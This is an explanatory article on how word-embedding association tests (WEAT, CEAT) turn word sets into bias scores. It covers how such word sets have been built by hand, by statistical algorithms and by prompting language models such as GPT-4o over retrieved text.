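# Using a Large Language Model to Build the Word Sets for Bias Audits

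## How an association test turns word sets into a bias score

An association test for social bias measures whether a body of text, or a language model trained on text, links one group of people more closely than another to some trait or role. The person who runs the test supplies lists of words. Some lists name groups ("she, woman, sister" and "he, man, brother"), and others name things that might go with a group ("career, salary, office" and "home, parents, marriage"). A formula then reduces the lists to one number. Social scientists run these tests on archives as well as on software. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists applications to clinical notes, legal opinions, court proceedings and 200 years of stereotypes about social groups.

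For most of the method's history, people compiled the word lists by hand. Since 2025, some bias auditors have given that job to a large language model. The model may pick words from the text being audited or generate them from what it learned in training. Whether this is a good idea depends on how the words are used in the formula.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An association test uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm computes the numbers from a very large collection of text by tracking which words occur near each other. The first tests used GloVe, a public set of embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web pages. It holds 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each. These embeddings are static, which means that a word has the same list in every sentence.

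Each list can stand for an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For one word with the numbers $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and another with $v_1,\dots,v_n$ it is

$$\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_nv_n}{\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_n^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0 and opposite arrows score −1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

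Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, call cosine similarity "an imperfect mathematical proxy for semantic similarity". Bias researchers are interested in part of that imperfection, because two words can lie close together when writers use them in similar contexts, even if their meanings have little in common. For example, *programmer* may lie closer to *man* than to *woman*, although its dictionary definition does not mention gender.

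### The four word sets

A single comparison of that kind is weak evidence, since most words have several meanings and any one pair is noisy. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) therefore introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares small sets of words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), prints the word lists in full.

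The design comes from a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. A person at a keyboard sorts words into categories as fast as possible, with two categories sharing each key. Some people are quicker when female names share a key with family words than when they share one with career words. Researchers infer that these people associate women more strongly with family than with career. Psychologists still disagree about what the IAT measures. WEAT keeps the IAT's categories and words but replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

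A test needs four sets. In the career and family test, which has become the standard example, they are:

- X, male names: John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill
- Y, female names: Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna
- A, career words: executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career
- B, family words: home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives

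X and Y are the target sets, which usually stand for social groups. A and B are the attribute sets, which usually stand for the traits or roles whose link to the groups is being tested. In two of the ten original tests, however, the targets are school subjects, such as mathematics and the arts, and the attributes are male and female terms. "Word set" covers both kinds, and much of the literature says "seed set" or "word list" instead. Auditors usually order the sets so that a positive score indicates the stereotypical association and a negative score indicates its reverse (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024, *The BIAS Detection Framework*).

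### From cosines to an effect size

The calculation begins with one target word $w$ and its association score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

A word's score is its average similarity to the A words minus its average similarity to the B words. If *John* has an average cosine of 0.25 with the career words and 0.15 with the family words, its score is 0.10, which places *John* on the career side.

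Every word in X and Y gets a score in this way. The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average scores, $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{all}}}$$

In an invented test with two names on each side, *John* scores 0.10 and *Paul* 0.06, while *Amy* scores −0.02 and *Lisa* −0.06. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, so the gap is 0.12. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.073, gives an effect size of about 1.64.

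That figure uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by one less than the number of words. The population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words, gives 1.90 from the same data. The published formula does not specify which to use, and the choice noticeably changes the result when the lists are short. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report about 1.93 for their own four-word example. Their numbers give 1.92 with the population version and 1.66 with the sample version.

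By convention, effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are small, medium and large. The convention comes from Cohen's $d$, a standard measure in psychology, which normally divides the gap between two groups by the spread within each group and so has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the spread of all the words together, which increases as the gap widens. If all the X words shared one score and all the Y words another, the population standard deviation would be exactly half the gap. The effect size would then be 2, which is the maximum, as a footnote in the 2016 draft notes. GloVe's score of 1.81 on the career and family test is close to that maximum and would be above 4 on the usual Cohen's $d$ scale.

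People scored 0.72 on the same words in an online IAT with 38,797 usable participants. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against concluding from the higher score for web text that it is more biased than people are, because the "subjects" in their test are words and the subjects in an IAT are people.

### The permutation test

An effect size of 1.64 from four words might be luck. To check, WEAT uses a permutation test: pool the target words, split them again into two equal halves in every possible way, and see how often a random split separates the scores as well as the real one did. The quantity to compare is the sum of the X scores minus the sum of the Y scores. With $n$ words in each set, that is $n$ times the gap between the averages:

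$$S=n\,(\bar s_X-\bar s_Y)$$

Four words allow six splits.

| Words in the first half | $S$ |
|---|---|
| John, Paul (the real split) | 0.24 |
| John, Amy | 0.08 |
| John, Lisa | 0.00 |
| Paul, Amy | 0.00 |
| Paul, Lisa | −0.08 |
| Amy, Lisa | −0.24 |

The real split scores highest of the six possible splits, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. With only four words, no set of scores can produce a lower p-value, so the result can't meet the usual 0.05 threshold for significance however extreme the bias. Eight words on each side allow 12,870 splits and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.00008, which is one practical reason researchers treat eight words per set as a minimum.

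The original formula for the p-value counts only the splits that score strictly higher than the real one. In the example none do, so the p-value would be zero. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, a critical review of these methods, report that a later implementation changed "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", so that the real split counts as one of the possibilities. The floor of 1/6 holds only under the later rule. They also report that, because two sets of 25 words have about 126 trillion splits, the original implementation tried at most 100,000 of them, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off the curve.

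### What a large score can hide

A significant positive result means that the X group leans towards A over B more than the Y group does. It does not mean that X goes with A and Y with B, although people often read it that way. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) splits the ten original tests into their component cosines. In the career and family test, male names show almost no preference, with an average similarity of 0.18 to career words and 0.16 to family words. Female names have 0.09 and 0.23. Nearly all of the test's 1.81 score comes from female names being close to family words. Only two of the ten tests showed each target group significantly tied to its own attribute, and those were the harmless ones (flowers against insects, musical instruments against weapons).

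Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the gap. In the test of mathematics and arts words, mathematics is closer to male terms and arts to female terms, each by 0.01. The effect size is still 1.05, "large" by the usual convention, because the scores vary so little. The gap in the career and family test is roughly eight times as wide, but its effect size is less than twice as large.

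Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make the more basic objection that the test treats each association score as a single observation, even though it is an average over many cosines. The test therefore ignores the variation among those cosines. In their simulations, data with no built-in bias easily produced results similar to the published ones. They would replace the single score with a Bayesian model that accounts for the variation among individual word pairs.

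Cosine similarity works as a measure of meaning when embeddings spread out fairly evenly in all directions, and in many models they do not. Ono, Ross and Saiki sampled embeddings from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found an average cosine of 0.997 between arbitrary pairs, compared with 0.192 for GloVe. With GPT-2, the test therefore has to work with differences in the third decimal place. They applied a correction called whitening, which re-centres the embeddings and rescales them so that every direction has equal variance, and then reran the ten standard tests on seven models. Over 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. Effect sizes went up in some cases and down in others, so readers cannot simply discount older WEAT results by a fixed amount.

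### CEAT: many sentences per word

Newer language models compute a new embedding each time a word occurs, based on the sentence around it, so *bank* gets different numbers near *river* than near *loan*. But WEAT needs a single embedding for each word. An early workaround put each word into a bare template, such as "This is" followed by the word. Guo and Caliskan (2020) objected in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* that a few templates cover only a few contexts. They proposed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which uses sentences that people actually wrote.

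They used a corpus of 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. For every word in the four sets, they retrieved comments containing it and had the model under test compute an embedding of the word in each one. A word with a thousand sentences therefore has a thousand embeddings. Each test uses one embedding per word, so the number of possible tests grows quickly. With five words per set and two sentences per word, there are already $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations.

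CEAT therefore samples one embedding at random for each word and computes the ordinary WEAT effect size, $ES_i$, from that sample. Guo and Caliskan repeated this $N=10{,}000$ times for each test, which gave them a distribution of effect sizes instead of WEAT's single value.

To summarise the distribution they borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines the results of separate studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies measure one true effect and differ only through noise. A random-effects model lets the true effect itself vary from study to study. If it does vary, a fixed-effect analysis understates the uncertainty, as *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains for experiments with many subjects. In CEAT each draw plays the part of a study. The combined effect size is a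 weighted average:

$$CES=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,ES_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

$V_i$ is the within-sample variance. Guo and Caliskan define it as the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of that draw's effect size, so it records how widely the target words' association scores scatter inside one draw. In the four-name example it would be 0.0053. The between-sample variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$, records how much the effect sizes differ from one draw to the next, over and above what the $V_i$ account for. With $W_i=1/V_i$, the estimate is

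$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\frac{Q-(N-1)}{c},\quad Q=\sum W_iES_i^2-\frac{\left(\sum W_iES_i\right)^2}{\sum W_i},\quad c=\sum W_i-\frac{\sum W_i^2}{\sum W_i}$$

or zero if $Q$ is smaller than $N-1$. This is the estimator of DerSimonian and Laird, which *A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects* (2013) calls the most common choice.

Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.3, each with $V_i=0.005$. The between-sample variance is 0.425, so every draw gets a weight of 1/0.43, and the combined effect size is 0.90, the plain average. Unequal $V_i$ would hardly change this result, because 0.425 is so much larger than they are. In an ordinary meta-analysis, $V_i$ is the sampling error of a study's effect size, so large, precise studies count for more. In CEAT, $V_i$ measures how much cosine differences vary, which is a different quantity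 on a much smaller scale. The weighting therefore has little effect when the effect size varies much from sentence to sentence.

In a CEAT result, the combined effect size is more informative than the significance test, which depends heavily on how many draws the analyst chooses. The standard error of the combined effect size is $\sqrt{1/\sum v_i}$, which shrinks as draws are added. It is 0.38 for the three draws above, but it would be 0.0066 for 10,000 draws with the same spread, and a negligible combined effect of 0.02 would then be significant. On one of the race tests, Guo and Caliskan report a combined effect of 0.02 for the model BERT with a p-value below $10^{-7}$. When they cut the number of draws to 1,000, five previously significant results no longer were. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent studies, which they are not, because they reuse the same words.

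Even that depends on the sentences. These are the combined effect sizes for the career and family test on three language models from 2018 and 2019:

| Source of the figures | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Caliskan, random sentences | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Guo and Caliskan, same sentences for all models | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Husse and Spitz, replication | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

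ELMo's score is steady, but BERT's falls by more than half when the sentences change, and GPT-2's nearly vanishes in the replication. Both teams describe the method as stable, and it may well be over the full range of tests, but anyone who quotes a single CEAT score should also give the sentences used to compute it.

### The words come from outside the formula

Neither calculation checks the words. In *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness measurements, the WEAT function takes four word lists as its inputs, but the entries need not be words. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran WEAT on job postings, using the same arithmetic as for *John* and *Amy*, in two current embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The targets were 20 "agentic" postings, which stress drive and leadership, and 20 "communal" postings, which stress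 care and cooperation. The agentic postings lay closer to the male terms, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

A low p-value doesn't show that another reasonable word list would give the same result, because the permutation test only reshuffles the target words the auditor supplied. Often it wouldn't. Husse and Spitz, for example, found that replacing first names with group terms such as *woman* substantially affected which biases a test could detect. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan avoided choosing the words themselves by taking every word set from an earlier psychological study. An auditor who wants to test for something that psychologists never put into an IAT has to find the words elsewhere, and the choice of words, whether made by a person or a program, determines what the score measures.

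## How hand-made and earlier automatic word sets are built, and how they fail

Someone building a word set by hand has to define the concept, collect candidate words, drop the ambiguous ones (*May* is a name, a month and a verb) and check that the rest occur often enough in the text. An auditor who uses a language model hands over some or all of this work. People and simpler programs often did it badly, and their results are the baseline for judging whether the model is an improvement.

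### Where the words came from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and traced their origins. They found seven kinds of source:

| Source | Papers (of 18) | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a corpus | 7 | Frequent identity terms in Wikipedia | Unsuitable words slip in unless someone cleans the list |
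| Re-used from earlier bias research | 7 | The WEAT lists | Words may be rarer, or mean something else, in the new text |
| Borrowed from social science | 6 | IAT words, personality adjectives | Researchers may trust the source and skip their own checks |
| Curated by the researchers | 5 | Words picked after close reading | The researchers' own biases |
| Adapted from dictionaries and lexicons | 3 | Lists of positive and negative words | Earlier checks may not hold in a new field |
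| Crowd-sourced | 2 | Words that online workers rated or approved | The crowd's stereotypes enter the list |
| Taken from population data | 2 | Names from the US census | Centred on the US, with crude categories |

The counts add up to more than 18 because some papers used several sources. Seven papers had already used statistics to extract words from a corpus, so this method predates prompting a language model.

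Antoniak and Mimno could not always find out why researchers had chosen their words. Some lists existed only in code. For one paper they never found the full list, and for several they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment. They also saw researchers adopt lists only because an earlier paper had published them.

### Bad words and bad sets

The unpleasant words in the original WEAT include *cancer*, *poverty*, *jail* and *divorce*. If a text mentions cancer more often in connection with one group, that group scores as more unpleasant even if no writer expresses dislike of it. A "domestic work" list from Empath, a text-analysis tool from 2016, includes *mom* and *mum* alongside *vacuum* and *laundry*. An auditor who uses it to test whether a text links women to housework is partly testing whether *mother* is similar to *mom*. Empath's makers asked crowd workers to vet the words,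 but its "ugliness" list still contains *fat*, *chubby*, *obese* and *wrinkled*, which makes a stereotype about fat and old people part of the definition.

Antoniak and Mimno class these as definitional problems, in which the list covers more than the concept or defines it too crudely, as when first names stand in for race. Other problems are lexical, which means they come from properties of the words, such as frequency and part of speech. For example, changes to the training text shift a score more when the words are rare, and names can give a different result from pronouns.

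A set can also fail as a whole, even if each word looks reasonable. One published pair of lists represents Black and white Americans by surname, and 19 of the 20 surnames are the same in both. To measure this, Antoniak and Mimno ranked the entire vocabulary along the direction from one set's average vector to the other's. They then compared the two sets' average ranks, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1. The career and family sets scored 0.93, and the surname sets scored 0.05.

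The number of words also matters, and in some methods so does their pairing. A method from 2016 finds a "gender direction" by subtracting each female word from a male partner (*he* and *she*, *man* and *woman*). When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners, that direction became much less clear. WEAT averages over whole sets, so pairing does not affect it.

In their most telling experiment, they imagine a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography books. They took six female word sets from published papers and measured how close each lay to the average of the unpleasant words. The six sets gave similar results for romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography. The two genres looked the same with some sets and quite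 different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the set came from. One set may account for part of this variation because it lists stereotypically female jobs (*nanny*, *librarians*, *socialite*), which don't represent women in the way that *she* and *sister* do. But an auditor who searched the literature for a female word set could easily have picked it.

A year later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt everything from the paper's description and emails with Antoniak. They reread the 18 papers and confirmed the counts of sources. They also confirmed that female word sets from different papers give inconsistent results and that shuffling the pairs can blur the gender direction.

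The reproduction confirmed one result only in part. In the original study, the more alike two opposing sets were, the less cleanly the 2016 method could separate them. The reproduction found the same pattern in Wikipedia and *New York Times* text, but in the Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed. The general warning about word choice is therefore better supported than any single rule for avoiding problems. The team also released a toolkit that lets researchers run these checks on their own lists.

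### Steering a score

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed mathematically how the choice of attribute words can produce a bias score from neutral words. With one attribute word on each side, $x$ and $y$, the association score of a target word $w$ is

$$\cos(\vec w,\vec x)-\cos(\vec w,\vec y)=\frac{1}{\lVert\vec w\rVert}\left(\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec x}{\lVert\vec x\rVert}-\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec y}{\lVert\vec y\rVert}\right)$$

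Here $\vec w\cdot\vec x$ is the top of the cosine fraction and $\lVert\vec x\rVert$ is the length of the arrow for $x$. In GloVe and in word2vec, another widely used set of static embeddings, the dot product $\vec w\cdot\vec x$ reflects how strongly the two words co-occur in the training text. If $w$ is neutral between $x$ and $y$, its dot products with them are equal. But the length of an arrow depends on how frequent its word is, so a neutral word scores zero only if $x$ and $y$ are equally frequent.

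Suppose $x$ has length 4 and $y$ has length 3. If $\vec w\cdot\vec x/\lVert\vec w\rVert$ and $\vec w\cdot\vec y/\lVert\vec w\rVert$ are both 1.2 for a neutral word $w$, its cosines with $x$ and $y$ are 0.30 and 0.40, and its score is the difference, −0.10. If both values are 0.6 for a second neutral word, its cosines are 0.15 and 0.20, and its score is −0.05. Anyone comparing the two words would find a bias because their scores differ, even though neither word favours $x$ or $y$.

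Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the effect of word frequency often goes unnoticed in tests of gender, because *man* and *woman*, or *boy* and *girl*, are about equally common in most text. Other sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, may not be equally common. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues computed anti-Black WEAT scores from social media posts in different metropolitan areas. The scores correlated strongly with several measures of racial animus, but only because of how often the names in the word sets occurred. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) lists sensitivity to word frequency and to the choice of words among WEAT's known problems.

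The second demonstration by Ethayarajh and colleagues uses a single word in each of the four sets. The effect size is then always 2 or −2, its limits, however small the difference in cosines. An auditor can reverse the result by changing the attribute words. *Door* is more male than *curtain* when the test uses *masculine* against *feminine*, but more female when it uses *woman* against *man*, with an effect size of 2.0 both times.

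They report both results as highly significant, with p-values of zero, but that part of the argument is weak because two target words allow only two splits, so the p-value is 0.5 once the real split is counted. The reversal of direction is still real and does not depend on the p-value. Results are harder to manipulate with sets of eight words than with sets of one, because each word moves the average less, but an auditor who tries several lists and reports only one can still influence the result to some extent.

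### Algorithms that find the words

Before researchers could ask a language model for a list, they tried to automate the choice with statistics. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, designed an algorithm whose main inputs are an embedding and a list of names. Nobody has to tell it which groups or biases to look for. They gave it first names from US Social Security records, and it worked in four steps:

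1. Remove names whose embeddings mostly reflect another meaning, such as *May* and *Virginia*.
2. Sort the remaining names into 12 clusters of similar embeddings.
3. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 clusters, which turn out to cover topics such as food, jobs and sports.
4. Within each topic, assign every word to the nearest name cluster, and keep the three words that lean most strongly towards each cluster.

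The output is one association test per topic. Each test contains several groups of names and the three words matched to each group. One test matched *registered nurse*, *homemaker* and *chairwoman* to a group that included Janice, Jeanette and Mattie. The names in that group are 98% female, with an average birth year of 1968.

A program that searches thousands of words for strong associations will find some even in noise. To guard against this, Swinger and colleagues rotated the name embeddings at random, which breaks any real link between names and words but keeps the names' positions relative to each other. They repeated the word selection for each of 10,000 rotations, so the p-value accounts for the search. The p-value is roughly the share of rotations in which the newly chosen words scored at least as high as those chosen from the original data. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then keeps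 the expected share of false findings to 5%.

The team also asked US crowd workers to match the word triples to the groups of names, based on society's stereotypes rather than their own views. The check covered the 12 highest-ranked tests for each of three embeddings.

| Embedding | Significant name–word associations | Crowd's top choice agreed with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 235 | 72% |
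| fastText (web pages) | 160 | 80% |
| GloVe (web pages) | 442 | 48% |

Workers had about eight groups to choose from on average, so even 48% is well above chance. Still, about half of the GloVe associations they checked did not match a stereotype they recognised. The workers were also a select group, since only 37% of applicants passed a qualifying test on which names belong together.

The algorithm found a cluster of Israeli names that an American auditor might not have thought to test, but it found a sizeable Asian American cluster only when the team switched from first names to surnames. The method can miss any group whose names are not distinctive. It also can't be directed at a particular bias, so an auditor who wants to test for one has to run the search and hope that it appears.

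Guo and Caliskan wanted attribute sets for groups defined by both race and gender, but the IAT literature covered only one such group, African American women. For each candidate word, their detector compares the average cosine similarity to one group's names with the average for another group's names. It links a word to African American women if the word clears a threshold in a comparison with at least one other group, such as European American men. A second version then removes words that also score highly for women or African Americans in general, to keep only stereotypes specific to the combination, such as *hair weaves*.

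They tested both versions on 98 words. Most were attributes that people had listed for various groups in an earlier survey, and the rest were unrelated words from WEAT. The reported accuracies look high next to the chance rates of 6% to 14% that the paper gives for comparison. But those rates correspond exactly to 14, 13, 9 and 6 words out of 98, which appear to be the numbers of words that belonged to each category. Accuracy also counts correct rejections, so a program that rejected all 98 words would have done better on every task:

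| Task | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from rejecting every word |
|---|---|---|
| African American women, all stereotypes | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, all stereotypes | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| African American women, specific stereotypes | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, specific stereotypes | 65.3% | 93.9% |

The detector may still be useful, because Guo and Caliskan set its thresholds to balance hits against false alarms rather than to maximise accuracy. But they chose those thresholds on the same 98 words, which inflates the results. They acknowledge that searching an entire vocabulary would be a different problem and would need new human judgements.

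### Word sets for different regions

In *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2024) questioned whether career versus family is the right contrast everywhere. They collected web pages from five regions and kept the passages that contained gendered words such as *wife* or *brother*. They used a topic model, a program that groups passages by subject, to find the main topics in each region, and labelled the topics with help from the language model Llama 2. They counted a topic as female if, on average, passages about women belonged to it more strongly than passages about men.

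The next step was to pair female topics with male ones. Each topic's embedding was the average of the embeddings of its top ten words. Two topics formed a pair if the female topic's similarity to *she* was within 0.01 of the male topic's similarity to *he*, or if the same held with *she* and *he* swapped. For Africa this paired *marriage and relationships* with *sports and football*, a plausible contrast, but for Europe it paired *luxury sailing* with *UK government taxation policies*. The rule does not check whether the topics are alternatives to each other, as career and family arguably are.

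Borah and colleagues turned the pairs into association tests by extracting keywords for each topic and having GPT-4 supply common male and female names for each region. A language model therefore already generated part of the target sets, although the traits were still chosen statistically. They scored Reddit posts and United Nations speeches, not the web pages the topics came from.

Six annotators from each region except Oceania took a reaction-time test modelled on the IAT. Several of the new pairs produced a bigger gap than the family and career pair did. One was *obituaries and genealogy* against *Christian theology* in Europe, but in the association tests the same pair scored 0.001 on Reddit and −0.405 on the UN speeches. With six people per region, it is hard to tell which measurement is wrong.

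Borah and colleagues also ran the original WEAT words on embeddings that they trained separately for each region. Some effect sizes stayed close to the original ones and others did not:

| Test | Original | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, by gender | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| Science and arts, by gender | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.33 | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
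| Pleasantness of European American and African American names | 1.28 | 0.01 | −0.45 | 0.62 | 1.29 | 0.49 |
| Pleasantness of flowers and insects | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

They take the differences as evidence that bias varies by region. That is reasonable for some rows. African American first names probably signal little in web pages from India or Singapore, so a test using them has little to measure there. But the last row, the harmless flowers and insects control, weakens this reading because its score fell steeply in every region, including North America. A change in attitudes toward insects is unlikely to explain the drop there. Each regional embedding comes from 282,000 passages, a tiny amount next to the 840 billion tokens behind GloVe, and from a different algorithm. Some of the differences from the original scores therefore probably reflect the smaller training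 text, and the study can't separate that effect from culture.

### Why people still write lists by hand

Some researchers still build word sets by hand even when they automate nearly everything else. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate 540 billion tokens of training text in ten Indian languages and filtered it with programs. For the bias audit, they compiled the WEAT words by hand, with 18 to 20 terms per set for each language. The sets cover gender, caste, race, religion, and region or language.

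In the Hindi text, the scores depended heavily on the style of writing. Effect sizes reached 1.58 for gender in stories and 1.73 for religion in how-to articles, and ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 for caste. Manoj and colleagues also compared the machine-written text with the web pages that the models had used as source material. For religion in textbook-style Hindi, the effect size was 1.43 in the web pages and 1.14 in the generated text, and they conclude that the generated text is less biased. They may be right, but they report no second word set, and given the findings of *Bad Seeds*, the gap of 0.29 might not hold with a different one.

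They then tried to reduce the religious bias by replacing about 20 stereotyped passages per target word with passages that reversed the stereotype. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. The edits targeted the test's own words, so even this small improvement may not extend to other words for the same groups.

The best argument for building word lists by hand is that people who know a society can choose words that carry the right meaning there. The caste lists are an example. Neither the original IAT words nor US census data could have supplied them, and, as Swinger and colleagues remark, an American researcher might not have thought to test for caste at all. People who choose words by hand can also give a reason for each choice, which a critic can then dispute.

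Building word sets by hand is slow and expensive. At 18 to 20 words per set and four sets per bias, testing five biases in ten languages requires 3,600 to 4,000 words. Groups and languages without research funding go untested, and existing lists depend on the judgement of whoever compiled them. Researchers who choose words by hand can explain their choices, but many never wrote their reasons down. Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers record the origin of every set and the reasons behind it, check the frequency and similarity of the words, and repeat the measurement with alternative sets. Lists generated by a program need the same checks.

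## Extracting word sets from the audited text with retrieval and prompting

A language model can also find the words in the text under audit. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, using AI-written lessons for people training to be online tutors. Such lessons often describe invented students, and the model that wrote them may give a Nigerian student one kind of story and a German student another. The career and family lists wouldn't capture that difference, so an auditor needs the words that the lesson attaches to each student. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pick out these words. They then compared its word sets with sets that three people had made by hand, and compared the CEAT scores computed from each.

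### From lesson to score

The method has five steps:

1. A program splits the lesson into chunks, which are passages that each stay on one subject.
2. An embedding model computes one embedding for each chunk.
3. A search compares these embeddings with the embedding of a query and returns the closest chunks.
4. GPT-4o receives those chunks along with a prompt and lists the target and attribute words for each group.
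5. The lists go into the CEAT formulas.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a text for relevant passages and adding them to a prompt. Peng and colleagues name the technique but don't describe their search, so step 3 is the standard version.

Their "few-shot" prompt includes a few worked examples of gender, national and racial bias. It also requires GPT-4o to identify the groups accurately, extract every relevant term, keep to the text's own formatting and leave out anything it inferred. Without the last rule, GPT-4o might credit a German student with *efficiency* because the two often appear together in its training data. The *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) has a similar rule, under which the model Qwen3-32B may list only traits with explicit evidence in the text.

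The rules do not fully fit CEAT. Exhaustive extraction should produce lists of different lengths for different groups, but Peng and colleagues define the score for sets of equal size. In their published example, GPT-4o returned five attributes for every group, so the prompt or the code probably fixed the number. The annotators listed six for one group, and Peng and colleagues do not explain how the formula handled that. Some entries are phrases, such as *breaking traditional norms*, and it is unclear how a phrase gets a single embedding.

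The example is a lesson called "Profiles of Student Success: Inspiring Stories Across Diverse Backgrounds". Each of its six groups has three target words: a country or a similar label, the matching adjective and a student's name (*Nigeria*, *Nigerian*, *Aisha Mohammed*). GPT-4o and the annotators chose identical target words. Their attribute words differed more:

| Group and student | On both lists | Annotators only | GPT-4o only | Cosine similarity |
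|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Carlos Ramirez | talent, perseverance, discipline | analytical, structured environment | analytical mind, natural ability | 0.7628 |
| American, Sarah Thompson | independence, creativity, social consciousness | empathy, advocacy, leadership | entrepreneurial, individualism | 0.7833 |
| Chinese, Li Wei | precision, commitment, academic achievement, discipline | methodical | long-term goals | 0.8216 |
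| Nigerian, Aisha Mohammed | resilience, creativity, empowerment, innovation | resourcefulness | breaking traditional norms | 0.8040 |
| German, Michael Jensen | technical expertise, hands-on, vocational training, applied learning | practicality | practical skills | 0.8895 |
| Indian-American, Priya Patel | cultural heritage, innovation | holistic, responsibility, adaptability | tradition, modern medical practices, holistic approaches | 0.7627 |

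CEAT compares two groups at a time. When a lesson has more than two, Peng and colleagues score every pair and average the results. The average can hide a large bias between two of the groups. Six groups make 15 pairs, so if one pair scores 0.9 and the other 14 score zero, the lesson scores 0.06, which looks like no bias. Positive and negative scores can also cancel each other.

A word on both groups' lists also cancels out. *Discipline* is on the Mexican and Chinese lists, so it adds the same amount to both sides of the subtraction when those two groups are compared. A trait that the lesson gives to several groups therefore counts for less than a trait it gives to only one. That is reasonable for a test of differences between groups, but the test will miss a stereotype that the lesson applies to every foreign student.

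### What retrieval adds and what it can lose

Retrieval lets a model answer questions about a collection too large to fit in its prompt. A single lesson is rarely that large. GPT-4o accepts up to 128,000 tokens, the length of a substantial book, so Peng and colleagues could almost certainly have fit each whole lesson in the prompt. They don't report trying this, so there is no evidence that retrieval improved the word sets.

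Retrieval may have made the word sets worse. A search usually returns a fixed number of passages that best match a query. This works well when one passage contains the answer, but extracting word sets requires every passage that describes a group. If a lesson describes six groups, each in a separate chunk, and the search returns four chunks, at least two groups drop out of the audit. The model can't detect the omission because the missing chunks aren't in its input, and the CEAT score for the remaining groups will look normal.

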